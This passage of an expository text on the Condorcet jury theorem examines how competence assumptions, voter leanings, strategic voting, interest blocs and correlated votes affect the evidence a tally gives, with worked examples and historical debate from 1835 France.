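The referendum figure therefore depends on assuming that p is at least 1/2. Laplace defended this assumption by saying that if p could fall below 1/2, a court's decision would be worth no more than drawing lots. This is a reason to expect judges to do better than chance over many cases, but not necessarily in every case, as Laplace conceded by making an exception for shared prejudice.

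In the version with v, the tally is a sample of how people like these vote, and the integral gives the chance that most such people would vote as the majority of the sample did. The floor enters in one step, as the assumption that whatever most such people would say is true, and only this assumption connects the count to guilt.

Suppose instead that competence p has no floor and that its distribution is symmetric about 1/2, so that 0.4 is as probable as 0.6 and 0.1 as probable as 0.9. A tally of h votes for "true" and k for "false" has probability p^h (1 − p)^k if the proposition is true and (1 − p)^h p^k if it is false. Any value p gives the tally the same probability if the proposition is true as the equally likely value 1 − p does if it is false. Averaged over all values of p, the two probabilities are therefore equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior for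 any tally. A unanimous vote would convince the observer that the voters are either very good or very bad at the question, but would give no evidence of which.

Most observers are between these extremes. Let e be the chance that p is below 1/2, with the values below 1/2 distributed as a mirror image of those above it. Let L be the probability that Laplace's formula gives for the majority being right. If the voters are better than chance, the majority is right with probability L. If they are worse than chance, everything reverses, and it is right with probability 1 − L. With an even prior, the tally has the same total probability in both situations, so it leaves e unchanged, and

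probability that the majority is right = (1 − e) L + e (1 − L)

For a clear majority in a very large electorate, L is almost 1 and the result is almost exactly 1 − e.

| Chance e that p is below 1/2 | 12–0 | 507–493 | 5.2 million–4.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.67 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

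At e = 0.1, the unanimous jury of 12 already reaches the ceiling, so the referendum's other 9,999,988 votes add nothing. Whatever the observer's prior, a tally can multiply her odds by at most (1 − e)/e, which is 9 here. An electorate of any size is therefore no stronger evidence than one voter who is right 90% of the time. If she gave the proposition a probability of 0.2, a landslide in its favour can raise that only to 0.69.

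More votes on the same question cannot lower e, because they only make v more precise. To learn whether a group tends to be right on questions of this kind, the observer needs other evidence, such as the group's record on questions whose answers are now known.

The mirror-image assumption overstates the probability that the majority is right in a close vote. The referendum result leaves only 0.52 and 0.48 as plausible values of p, so the probability that the majority is right depends on how plausible these two values were relative to each other before the vote. An observer may be sure that voters are right more than 10% of the time and still find 0.48 nearly as plausible as 0.52. If she thinks 0.48 is two-thirds as plausible as 0.52, the referendum's majority is right with probability 0.6, however small her overall e.

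### The jury debate of 1835

Laplace's formula entered French politics in 1835, eight years after his death. Since 1831, the law had required eight votes out of twelve for a conviction. *Trial by jury* (1991) reports that when the Chamber of Deputies considered a return to seven in 1835, the mathematical physicist Arago strongly opposed it, arguing from probability theory. *By what majority?* (Hacking, 1990) quotes a speech from 14 August of that year, in which the speaker said that a 7–5 verdict was wrong about one time in four and an 8–4 verdict one time in eight, so one in eight people executed on an 8–4 vote was innocent. The left laughed and the centre loudly denied it. The law was still changed to require seven votes.

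The figure for 8–4 is Laplace's 1,093/8,192. For 7–5, his formula gives 0.29, somewhat worse than one in four. By "error" Laplace means a conviction on weaker proof than public safety requires. Many people convicted in error in this sense would still be guilty, so these figures are not the probability of the speaker's example, an innocent man on the scaffold. Poisson wrote that same year that "convictable" would be more exact than "guilty".

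Poisson also noted that juries had convicted only 7% of accused people by 7–5. Even if two-sevenths of those convictions were wrong, as Laplace's formula implied, 7–5 majorities would have wrongly convicted one accused person in fifty. He objected to the even prior too, because a defendant reaches trial only after an arrest and an indictment. He estimated from court records that the prior probability of guilt was 0.64. Using that prior in Laplace's formula lowers the probability of error for 7–5 from 0.29 to 0.19. When he also used his own estimate of the jurors' competence, he got 0.06.

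The statistician Jules Bienaymé returned to the debate in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages*, a talk to the Société philomatique in Paris in June 1838. Bru, Bru and Bienaymé (1997), in *La statistique critiquée par le calcul des probabilités*, describe him as almost alone in defending Laplace's statistics, and according to the biographical entry *Bienaymé, Irénée-Jules*, he sided with Laplace against Poisson on juries. He thought the formula was correct under its own assumptions, and credited Laplace with offering it only as a guide for good sense where there were no data. But he denied that the speakers of 1835 could draw their conclusions from it.

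One of his objections was that it applies to a single trial. He argued that inferring p from one verdict is like estimating the mixture of black and white balls in a bag after drawing one ball. Twelve independent votes are closer to twelve balls than to one, but the objection still has force for a jury, because twelve votes are consistent with a wide range of values of p. The probability that a 7–5 majority is wrong is 0.10 if jurors are right 75% of the time, 0.29 on Laplace's assumption and 0.40 if jurors are right 55% of the time. The objection has much less force for a large electorate, where the count determines v almost exactly and only the floor remains in doubt.

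Bienaymé also objected that the formula gives a juror the same chance of being right about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one, a point he believed Laplace had overlooked. He said that jurors take special care before writing the fatal "yes" and risk little by writing "no". Romeijn and Atkinson let the two competences differ and still get Laplace's integral, because their observer is equally ignorant about both. Bienaymé, however, claimed to know which was higher. Suppose he was right, and jurors vote to acquit an innocent defendant with a probability between 0.75 and 1, while their competence on guilty defendants may still be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The probability that a 7–5 conviction is wrong then drops from 0.29 to 0.016.

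## Voters who lean one way, and votes that are not judgments

Condorcet and Laplace gave votes for "true" and votes for "false" the same weight. Bienaymé thought jurors treat the two differently, and his objection applies well beyond juries. If voters lean towards one answer, a majority for that answer can be evidence against it.

To describe a voter who leans one way, let a be the probability that she votes yes (for "true") when the proposition is true, and b the probability that she votes yes when it is false. Her competence is then a on true propositions and 1 − b on false ones. A yes vote multiplies the odds of the proposition by a/b, and a no vote multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). A yes and a no from two voters with the same a and b cancel if the voters are equally competent on true and false propositions, as in Condorcet's model. Otherwise the two votes together still change the odds,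 unless a = b.

List works out the consequence for a yes majority with a margin of m and a minority of k:

likelihood ratio = (a/b)^m × [a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))]^k

The first factor comes from the surplus votes, as in Condorcet's formula. The second comes from the k opposed pairs, and it equals 1 when voters recognise true and false propositions equally well. If voters are better than chance at both but better at recognising true propositions, each opposed pair lowers the odds that the yes majority is right. With the lead fixed, the probability that it is right then falls towards 0 as the group grows. If they are better at recognising false propositions, the probability rises towards 1.

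### The break-even share

Suppose voters say yes 70% of the time when yes is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Their competence is then 0.70 when yes is right and 0.55 when no is right, both above one half. A yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is right by 0.70/0.45, or 1.56, and a no vote multiplies them by 0.30/0.55, or 0.545. One yes vote and one no vote together multiply the odds by 0.85.

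With an even prior and a two-vote lead for yes, the probability that the proposition is true is 0.71 at 2–0, 0.52 at 7–5, and 0.47 at 8–6. The 8–6 split among the 14 advisers would therefore now be a slight reason to reject the answer that most of them chose. At 101–99, the odds against yes are nearly 5 million to 1.

The tally is neutral when the yes votes push the odds up exactly as far as the no votes push them down. Taking logarithms and solving for the yes share gives the break-even share:

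break-even share = log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) / [log(a/b) + log((1 − b)/(1 − a))]

For these voters, the break-even share of yes votes is 0.606/(0.442 + 0.606), or 57.8%. Any yes majority below that is evidence against yes, whatever the prior. In a large group, about 70% will vote yes if yes is right and about 45% if it is wrong, so a 52% yes vote is much more likely if yes is wrong.

The break-even share always lies between b and a, and it can be far from one half. Voters who say yes to 99% of true propositions and 49% of false ones have a break-even share of 85%. A vote can be informative even if the voters do worse than chance on either the true or the false propositions. People who say yes to 90% of true propositions and 70% of false ones are usually wrong about the false ones, but a yes share above 81% still favours yes.

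Voters can also lean toward rejecting a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a climate panel that votes on whether the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Few experts would endorse so specific a claim even if it were true, because the evidence would fit 2.2 or 2.4 about as well. If 20% would endorse it when true and 3% when false, the break-even share of yes votes is about 9%, so a vote of 85 to 15 against the claim makes it more probable than before. It may still be improbable, because such a specific claim has a low prior.

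### The three tallies with a lean

The table gives the probability that yes is right when each tally is a yes majority and the prior is even:

| Tally for yes | No lean: 55% yes if true, 45% if false | Known lean: 70% if true, 45% if false | Unknown lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 0.917 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 507–493 | 0.943 | nearly 0 | 0.56 |
| 5.2 million–4.8 million | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 0.69 |

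With the known lean, the unanimous yes becomes stronger evidence for yes, while the other two yes majorities become strong evidence for no. If the same counts had been majorities for no, all three would strongly favour no. An observer therefore needs to know the count, which answer won, and which answer the voters lean towards.

The two "nearly 0" entries are no more believable than the near-certainty in the column beside them. A 52% yes vote among ten million voters fits neither an expected 70% nor an expected 45%, so it is mostly evidence that the observer was wrong about the lean.

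The last column allows for voters who lean one way. It assumes that the yes share averages 55% if the proposition is true and 45% if it is false, and that an unknown lean shifts both figures by the same amount. This shift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The referendum's 52% then requires a shift of −3 points if the proposition is true and +7 points if it is false. The smaller shift is 2.2 times as probable, so the probability that the proposition is true is 0.69. As with the one-half floor, more ballots would not help, but the group's votes on earlier questions would.

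### Votes by people who imagine being decisive

So far every voter has reported her own judgment. In a small committee, this may not be rational for everyone, even if all the voters only want the group to be right. Austen-Smith and Banks showed this in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996). In their model, sincere voting is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only her own strategy.

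A vote affects the result only when it is decisive. Suppose nine people decide by simple majority. A member whose evidence favours yes can ask what she should believe if the other eight have split 4–4, since only then does her vote matter. With Condorcet's symmetrical voters, she should believe what she already did, because the four votes on each side cancel.

With the 70% and 45% voters, however, each opposed pair lowers the odds. Her own evidence gives yes a probability of 0.61, but four opposed pairs bring it down to 0.45. She does better to vote no against her own evidence, because her yes would pass the proposition 5–4, and that 55.6% share is below the break-even share. If the rule required six votes of nine, she could vote sincerely, because 5–4 would fail and 6–3 is above the break-even share. According to the encyclopedia entry, later work found more generally that a suitable change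 to the voting rule can make sincere voting rational again.

Members also cannot all settle on voting against their own evidence. The member's reasoning assumed that the other eight voted sincerely. If they all vote no regardless of their evidence, their votes contain no information, and she should go back to following her own evidence. In equilibrium, voters may therefore follow their evidence only part of the time.

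### Reading a unanimous verdict

The effect is strongest when a conviction needs every vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically under that rule. Suppose a jury of 12 starts with a 50% prior probability of guilt. Each juror has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%.

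A juror whose evidence points to innocence affects the verdict only if the other 11 all vote guilty. If those 11 vote according to their own evidence, their votes favour guilt by 4^11, about 4 million to 1. Her own evidence divides that by four, so she should vote guilty. But if every juror reasons this way, they all vote guilty whatever their evidence. The 11 guilty votes then give her no evidence of guilt, and she should vote to acquit.

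In the equilibrium between these extremes, jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 58% of the time. The other 11 jurors' guilty votes then favor guilt by 36 to 1, and a juror's own evidence of innocence lowers this to 9 to 1. That is exactly her threshold for convicting, so she is willing to vote either way.

These jurors vote guilty with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.58, or 0.92, if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58, or 0.66, if he is innocent. Strategic voting has made them lean toward guilty. A guilty vote now multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.39, while a vote for acquittal still divides them by 4, because only jurors with evidence of innocence vote to acquit. The break-even share of guilty votes is 81%.

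| Vote for guilt | Likelihood ratio, honest jurors | Likelihood ratio, strategic jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 16.8 million | 50 |
| 11–1 | 1.05 million | 9 |
| 10–2 | 65,536 | 1.6 |
| 9–3 | 4,096 | 0.29 |

A unanimous guilty verdict from the strategic jury is still good evidence of guilt, with a posterior of 0.98, but a 9–3 vote to convict is evidence of innocence. Condorcet's formula with p = 0.8 would put the odds of guilt after that 9–3 vote at about 4,000 to 1.

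The unanimity rule also protects innocent defendants less well than a simple majority would. The strategic jury of 12 convicts 0.69% of innocent defendants and acquits 65% of guilty ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer point out that the risk to the innocent can grow with the size of the jury. With these numbers, it is 0.36% for four jurors and approaches 0.84% for very large juries. If seven votes of 12 were enough to convict, honest voting would be rational for these jurors, and they would convict 0.4% of the innocent and acquit only 2% of the guilty.

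The model leaves out that real jurors talk before they vote and that a hung jury can lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each of these features and finds general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity performs better than any other voting rule.

Talking before the vote changes what the final count means. Suppose the 12 jurors reveal their evidence honestly in a straw poll, as people who share the same threshold have reason to do. Any straw poll of at least 7–5 for guilt raises the odds of guilt above 9 to 1, so everyone then votes to convict. From the final 12–0, an outsider can infer only that the straw poll was at least 7–5 for guilt. The 12–0 vote therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 250, far below the 16.8 million that 12 separate honest votes would give.

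### Juries in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. They gave groups a decision structured like a jury's, in which each member had private information about which of two states was true. They varied the group size (three or six), the votes needed for the outcome that stood for conviction (a majority or all), and whether members could deliberate before voting.

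Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. But unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, the opposite of their prediction. A plausible reason is that under unanimity one juror who votes to acquit, whether honestly or by mistake, blocks the conviction. The experiment therefore supports discounting guilty votes under unanimity, but the exact ratios in the table depend on every juror playing the equilibrium strategy.

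A later paper, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022), studied both sequential and simultaneous votes. Order could matter because a juror who votes last, after hearing 11 guilty votes, knows that her vote is decisive. A juror in a simultaneous vote has to imagine being decisive, and some people may never do so.

This kind of strategic voting can reasonably be ignored in referendums and other votes with large electorates. A voter who thinks any yes share between 45% and 55% is equally likely should put the chance of an exact tie among ten million others at about one in a million. The encyclopedia entry argues that when the chance of deciding the result is this small, even a slight wish to be sincere or to express an opinion outweighs the strategic motive. But voters may also want to express support for a party or punish a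 government, and then their votes may not reflect a judgment about the proposition at all.

### Interest, loyalty and protest

Suppose a committee votes on whether a new drug is safe, and one member will vote yes because she owns shares in the manufacturer. If she would vote yes whether or not the drug is safe, her vote has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of a party member who follows the party line and a protester who votes no to embarrass the government, if they would have voted the same way whether or not the proposition was true.

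An observer who knows who these voters are can ignore their votes. If a jury votes 12–0 and three of its members are loyalists of this kind, then at p = 0.55 the remaining 9–0 vote implies a probability of 0.86 that the majority is right, compared with 0.917 for twelve real judgments.

A voter's interest may not fully determine her vote. If the shareholder would vote yes 95% of the time when the drug is safe and 85% of the time when it isn't, her yes multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by only 1.12, but her no divides them by 3. Members with the most to gain from one answer therefore provide the strongest evidence when they vote for the other.

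In a secret ballot the observer can't pick out a bloc's votes, but she can subtract them from the total if she knows the bloc's size. Suppose a million of the referendum's ten million voters would vote yes regardless, and the other nine million are symmetrical voters who are right 55% of the time. Subtracting the bloc from the 5.2 million yes votes leaves 4.2 million yes to 4.8 million no, so most of the voters who judged the question chose no. The bloc raises the break-even share from 50% to 55%, which is the million bloc votes plus half of the other nine million. For the voters with the 70% and 45% rates, the same bloc raises it from 57.8% to 62.1%.

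With symmetrical voters, the break-even share moves by half of the bloc's net size. A yes bloc that exceeds the no bloc by 4% of the electorate, or 400,000 people, therefore accounts for the referendum's entire lead. In the jury of 1,000, a net bloc of 14 is enough. Someone who cannot estimate the balance of the blocs to within a few percentage points learns very little from a 52% vote, even if everyone outside the blocs voted on the evidence.

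### When such votes cancel

Defenders of large electorates reply that people who vote yes for bad reasons and people who vote no for bad reasons cancel out, leaving the decision to those who judged the question. This is correct if the two groups are the same size, since the margin is then what it would have been without them.

It is also nearly correct if each of these people is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. Four million voters who toss coins would typically produce a net lead of about 2,000 votes, which is negligible beside 400,000. Such voters have a larger effect in a small group. If each of 12 jurors has a 40% chance of being a coin-tosser, and the others are right 55% of the time, the average competence falls to 0.53 and the probability that a 12–0 verdict is right falls from 0.917 to 0.81.

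Voters' leanings don't cancel out when something pulls many of them the same way. A tax proposal may benefit 60% of voters whether or not it would reduce the deficit, and a governing party may have more loyal supporters than its rivals. Nothing makes the opposing groups equal in size, and a larger electorate doesn't help, because the imbalance grows in proportion to the number of voters.

Equal numbers of loyalists on each side cancel out only for an observer who already knows how competent the other voters are. Adding 100 loyalists to each side of a 12–0 vote produces the 112–100 vote that Laplace distrusted. His formula then gives a probability of 0.79 that the majority is right, instead of 0.9999, because the loyalists make the 12 look as if they were nearly guessing.

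Votes cast from self-interest can still be good evidence about a different proposition. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller 1996) reviews a version of the jury theorem that allows for conflicting interests, and the encyclopedia entry discusses similar theorems for voters who each judge what is best for themselves. Suppose every voter in the referendum asks only whether she would gain from the proposal, and is right 70% of the time. If a share g of the electorate would gain, the expected yes vote is 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g), so a result of 52% implies that about 55% of voters would gain. If the 70% is accurate, this is strong evidence that the proposal serves most people's interests. It is also evidence for the proposition on the ballot if that proposition is "most citizens will be better off", which is almost the same claim. But "the new bridge will be safe" could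 be false even if most voters stood to gain from building it.

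## Shared evidence and correlated votes

Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake, because they share evidence. They also lack the same evidence, such as a document nobody has found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists less obvious common causes, including a language or method that shapes how everyone thinks about the question, or a hot and noisy room.

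Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, use an example to explain why common causes break Condorcet's independence premise. An observer knows that the defendant is guilty and hears that the first ten jurors all voted to acquit. She will conclude that the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the votes were independent, she could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten, because she already knew the defendant was guilty.

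The correlation ρ measures how strongly one voter's being right is linked to another's. Two voters who are each right with probability p are both right with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.55 and ρ = 0.1, a voter is right 59.5% of the time when another voter is right, and 49.5% of the time when the other is wrong. Few people would notice such a weak link in a small committee, but it removes almost all the evidence that a referendum result would otherwise provide.

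### When every juror sees the same evidence

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through a shared body of evidence. Whether the defendant is guilty affects what evidence reaches the court, and that evidence affects how the jurors vote. The model also includes an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but can still be wrong, for example when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Here, a juror's competence is the probability that he interprets the evidence as the ideal observer would. The jurors interpret any given body of evidence independently.

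By the law of large numbers, the majority of a very large jury almost certainly agrees with the ideal observer. It cannot do better than her, because the jurors have no other evidence. Extra jurors correct each other's misreadings but add no evidence, so as the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The same reasoning limits how much anyone can infer from a known count. Let q be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and let s be the probability that a juror reads it correctly. Condorcet's argument about opposed votes still works, but it now applies to the evidence and not to guilt itself. A tally with margin m for guilt is S = (s/(1 − s))^m times as probable if the evidence points to guilt as it is if the evidence points to innocence. The evidence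 points to guilt with probability q if the defendant is guilty and 1 − q if he is innocent, so

likelihood ratio = (qS + 1 − q) / ((1 − q)S + q)

When the margin is large, S is enormous and the ratio settles at q/(1 − q). If the evidence misleads one time in ten, that limit is 9. With an even prior and jurors who read the evidence correctly 55% of the time, the three tallies give these probabilities that the majority is right:

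| Tally | Independent votes, p = 0.55 | Shared evidence, q = 0.9 and s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 0.917 | 0.834 |
| 507–493 | 0.943 | 0.855 |
| 5.2 million–4.8 million | nearly 1 | 0.900 |

If the jurors read the evidence correctly 70% of the time, a 12–0 verdict already gives a 0.900 probability that the majority is right, and a larger vote cannot raise it. The same ceiling applied to an observer with a 10% doubt that voters beat chance, once Laplace's floor was removed, but here the doubt is about whether the shared evidence is misleading.

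The ceiling may be too low for a criminal court. Suppose a court convicts only if the posterior probability of guilt exceeds 0.95. With q = 0.9 and an even prior, no vote can justify a conviction. Dietrich and List point out that in such a case even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough. Better evidence raises the ceiling, but the prior still matters. If the evidence points to guilt in 95% of cases where the defendant is guilty and in 2% of cases where he is innocent, a large guilty majority multiplies the odds of guilt by 47.5. The posterior is then 0.98 with an even prior, which is enough to convict, but only 0.92 with a prior of 0.2.

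The argument assumes that jurors have no evidence except what they share. Courts come close to this, because jurors are legally required to ignore whatever they learn elsewhere. Dietrich and List contrast this with a jury in which each member views the crime scene from a different position and finds a separate clue. A larger jury then has more evidence, and Condorcet's theorem applies. A more realistic example is several doctors who each run a new test on the same patient, but the encyclopedia entry notes that the patient's physiology might spoil every test.

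One way to try to keep Condorcet's model is to treat the shared causes as known, because the votes are independent once the witnesses, reports and conditions are fixed. But some witnesses lie and some reports are false, and voters who rely on them are probably worse than chance. The encyclopedia entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because fixing enough details to make the votes independent will usually produce some cases in which voters are more often wrong than right.

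### Opinion leaders

A newspaper, a party leader or a respected scientist can link people's votes in a similar way. In the standard model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, a leader who does not vote forms an opinion. Each voter adopts it with probability π and otherwise relies on her own judgment.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts this influence into a correlation. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, then ρ = π², where π is the probability that a voter follows the leader. Two votes are linked only if both voters follow the leader, which happens with probability π² and makes their votes identical. The correlation is only 0.01 if voters follow the leader 10% of the time, and 0.09 if they do so 30% of the time.

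Suppose a leader and the voters are each right 55% of the time, and voters follow the leader 30% of the time. In a large electorate, 68.5% vote correctly when the leader is right (the 30% who follow him and 55% of the rest), but only 38.5% do when he is wrong. The majority is therefore right exactly when the leader is, so an electorate of millions is right 55% of the time, the same as a single voter.

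A less influential leader does not do this damage. If voters follow him 5% of the time, 52.3% still vote correctly when he is wrong, so a large electorate outvotes him. If his influence is below a certain limit, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Karge gives this limit for any number of options. With two options and voters who are right with probability p, it is (2p − 1)/(2p), which is 9% when p is 55% and 29% when p is 70%. These limits correspond to correlations between votes of about 0.008 and 0.08.

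For a leader whose competence λ differs from the voters', Karge's formula is

ρ = π²λ(1 − λ) / (μ(1 − μ)), where μ = πλ + (1 − π)p

Here μ is the voters' competence after the leader has influenced them. If the leader is right 90% of the time and each voter follows the leader 30% of the time, the voters' competence rises from 0.55 to 0.655, and the correlation between their votes is only 0.036. This is an easy way for opinion leaders to make majorities more reliable, which Estlund showed in 1994 can happen under certain conditions, as Pivato (2017) reports in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*.

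The formula also gives a correlation of zero when the leader is always right or always wrong. In both cases, the right answer determines his opinion, so once that answer is given, one voter's vote gives no further information about another's. But a leader who is always wrong lowers the voters' competence from 0.55 to 0.385, and their majority is then almost certain to be wrong. Correlation measures how much the voters' success varies from question to question. If a source always misleads them on a certain kind of question, the effect appears as low competence on those questions.

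The jury with shared evidence fits this model too, with the evidence in place of the leader. Jurors toss a coin whenever they don't follow the evidence. Since they have no knowledge of their own, the evidence determines a large jury's verdict even if it influences them only slightly.

### The effective number of votes

A common shortcut is to ask how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated votes cast. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance of the share that votes correctly is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For N independent voters it is p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives

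effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is positive, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Votes cast | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between votes, the referendum's ten million votes are equivalent to about ten independent votes, split roughly 5.2 to 4.8. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.55, that lead of 0.4 votes gives a probability of 0.52 that the majority is right.

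The effective number is only a guide, because it matches the spread of the results but not the shape of their distribution. In the example where voters follow an opinion leader 30% of the time, it is about 11. A majority of 11 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time is right with probability 0.63, but the majority in that example is right with probability only 0.55. The guide also fails for the jury with shared evidence. If q = 0.9 and s = 0.7, each juror is right with probability 0.66 and the correlation is 0.064, so a very large jury has an effective number of about 16. A 70% majority of 16 independent votes would be right with probability 0.98, but a 70% majority of this jury is right with probability 0.90.

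It can also matter which voters share a source. Suppose nine people vote, five of whom rely on one report, two on a second and two on a third. Each report is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and its readers always vote as it suggests. If the vote is 5–4, the largest group's report disagrees with the other two, so the majority is right with probability 0.3. Pivato mentions Owen's related 1986 result that an indirect vote, such as an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one when voters within subgroups are correlated. In this example, the direct vote always follows the largest group, so it is right 70% of the time. Giving each group one vote raises this to 78.4%.

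### Why more voters stop helping

For a large electorate, a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Ladha applied to juries in 1993, gives a more exact method than counting effective votes. If the voters are interchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of votes does not depend on who cast which, their votes can be modelled as if a common competence were drawn at random for each question and the voters then voted independently with that competence. The competence might be 0.7 on an easy question and 0.4 on one the newspapers got wrong.

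Let g be the density of this common competence, meaning the curve that describes how often each value occurs on questions of this kind. In a large electorate, the share that votes correctly is almost exactly equal to the common competence. If a share f votes "true" and the proposition is true, then f of the voters were right. If the proposition is false, 1 − f of them were right. Provided that voters are equally good at recognising true and false propositions, the likelihood ratio is therefore

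g(f) / g(1 − f)

In a large electorate, the probability that the majority is right depends on the relative plausibility of the two competence levels that could have produced the vote, and not on the number of voters. Ten thousand votes are enough to estimate the underlying vote share f to within about half a percentage point, and ten million only make the estimate more precise. If an observer considers a competence of 0.48 two-thirds as plausible as 0.52, she gives the referendum's 52% majority a probability of 0.6 of being right. Counting more ballots would not change that probability, because it would not change how often 52% of voters are right compared with 48%.

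The models of Condorcet, Laplace, and Dietrich and List use different choices of g. Condorcet put all of g at a single known value. Laplace spread it evenly above one half and put none below, so g(1 − f) is zero for any majority, and a large electorate's majority is certainly right. Dietrich and List put weight q at s and weight 1 − q at 1 − s, which gives the limit q/(1 − q) again.

If g doesn't change abruptly near one half, then g(0.52) and g(0.48) are nearly equal, and a close result in a huge electorate is weak evidence. The encyclopedia entry's jury theorem assumes only that a competence of 0.52 is at least as common as 0.48, 0.6 at least as common as 0.4, and so on. Under that assumption, a large majority is never evidence against its own answer, though it may not be strong evidence for it.

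A convenient choice for g is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to x^(a − 1) (1 − x)^(b − 1). Its mean, which is the voters' average competence, is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two votes is 1/(a + b + 1). Dividing g(f) by g(1 − f) gives

likelihood ratio = (f/(1 − f))^(a − b)

For an average competence of 0.55 and ρ = 0.1, a is 4.95 and b is 4.05, so the exponent is 0.9. With ρ = 0.01, a and b are 54.45 and 44.55, and the exponent is 9.9. With an even prior, the probability that the majority of a large electorate is right is:

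| Majority's share | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | Independent votes, ten million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.52 | 0.69 | nearly 1 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.88 | nearly 1 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.98 | nearly 1 |
| 80% | 0.78 | above 0.9999 | nearly 1 |
| 95% | 0.93 | above 0.9999 | nearly 1 |

If votes are independent, the odds that the referendum majority was right are 10^34,860 to 1. A correlation between votes of ρ = 0.01 reduces them to 2.2 to 1, and ρ = 0.1 reduces them to 1.07 to 1. Correlation also makes the result unsurprising, although it is about 190 standard deviations from the prediction under independence. The share that votes correctly has a standard deviation around 55% of five percentage points when ρ = 0.01 and sixteen when ρ = 0.1, so both 52% and 48% are ordinary results. The value of ρ for real groups has to be estimated from their voting records.

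The 0.69 matches the figure for an unknown lean of five points because in both cases a shared factor moves the result by about five points.

Before the vote, the majority of a huge electorate has a probability of about 0.84 of being right if the correlation between votes, ρ, is 0.01, and about 0.62 if ρ is 0.1. A 52% result lowers that probability in both cases.

For smaller groups, the same distribution gives a likelihood ratio that still depends on the number of voters:

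| Tally | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | 0.917 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 507–493 | 0.943 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 5.2 million–4.8 million | nearly 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

When votes are correlated, the unanimous jury of 12 is more likely to be right than the majority of the jury of 1,000. Correlation only slightly weakens the evidence from 12 votes, because with so few votes chance errors matter more than shared ones, but it removes almost all the evidence from the larger jury's vote. At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a unanimous jury of 12 is as likely to be right as an 80% majority among ten million voters.

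The choice of a beta distribution matters mainly for lopsided results. If g were instead a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, at ρ = 0.1 the probabilities for majorities of 52%, 60% and 80% would change by no more than 0.01, but the probability for 95% would fall from 0.93 to 0.86. The probability for 95% depends on how often nearly everyone is wrong compared with how often nearly everyone is right, and both are so rare that the mean and the correlation do not determine their frequencies. A common failure that leads almost everyone to the same wrong answer would lower this probability much further.

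### When majorities stay reliable

Most theorems about correlated votes concern the probability, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. They show which kinds of correlation prevent a large electorate from becoming reliable.

The economist Krishna Ladha proved one of the most general in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, state it as a lower bound:

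probability that the majority is right ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of right votes minus half the total votes, and σ² is the variance of the number of right votes, including the covariances between pairs. If the average competence stays above one half and the average correlation falls to zero as the group grows, d² grows faster than σ² and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. The bound can be well below the actual probability. For a very large electorate with an average competence of 0.55, the bound is 0.91 if ρ = 0.001 and 0.50 if ρ = 0.01, but under the beta distribution the probability is 0.84 in the second case.

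Pivato extends this result to many voting rules and to questions with more than two answers. His extension holds if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. Voters may influence each other through a social network if it is not too densely connected, and they may deliberate if nobody is too influential.

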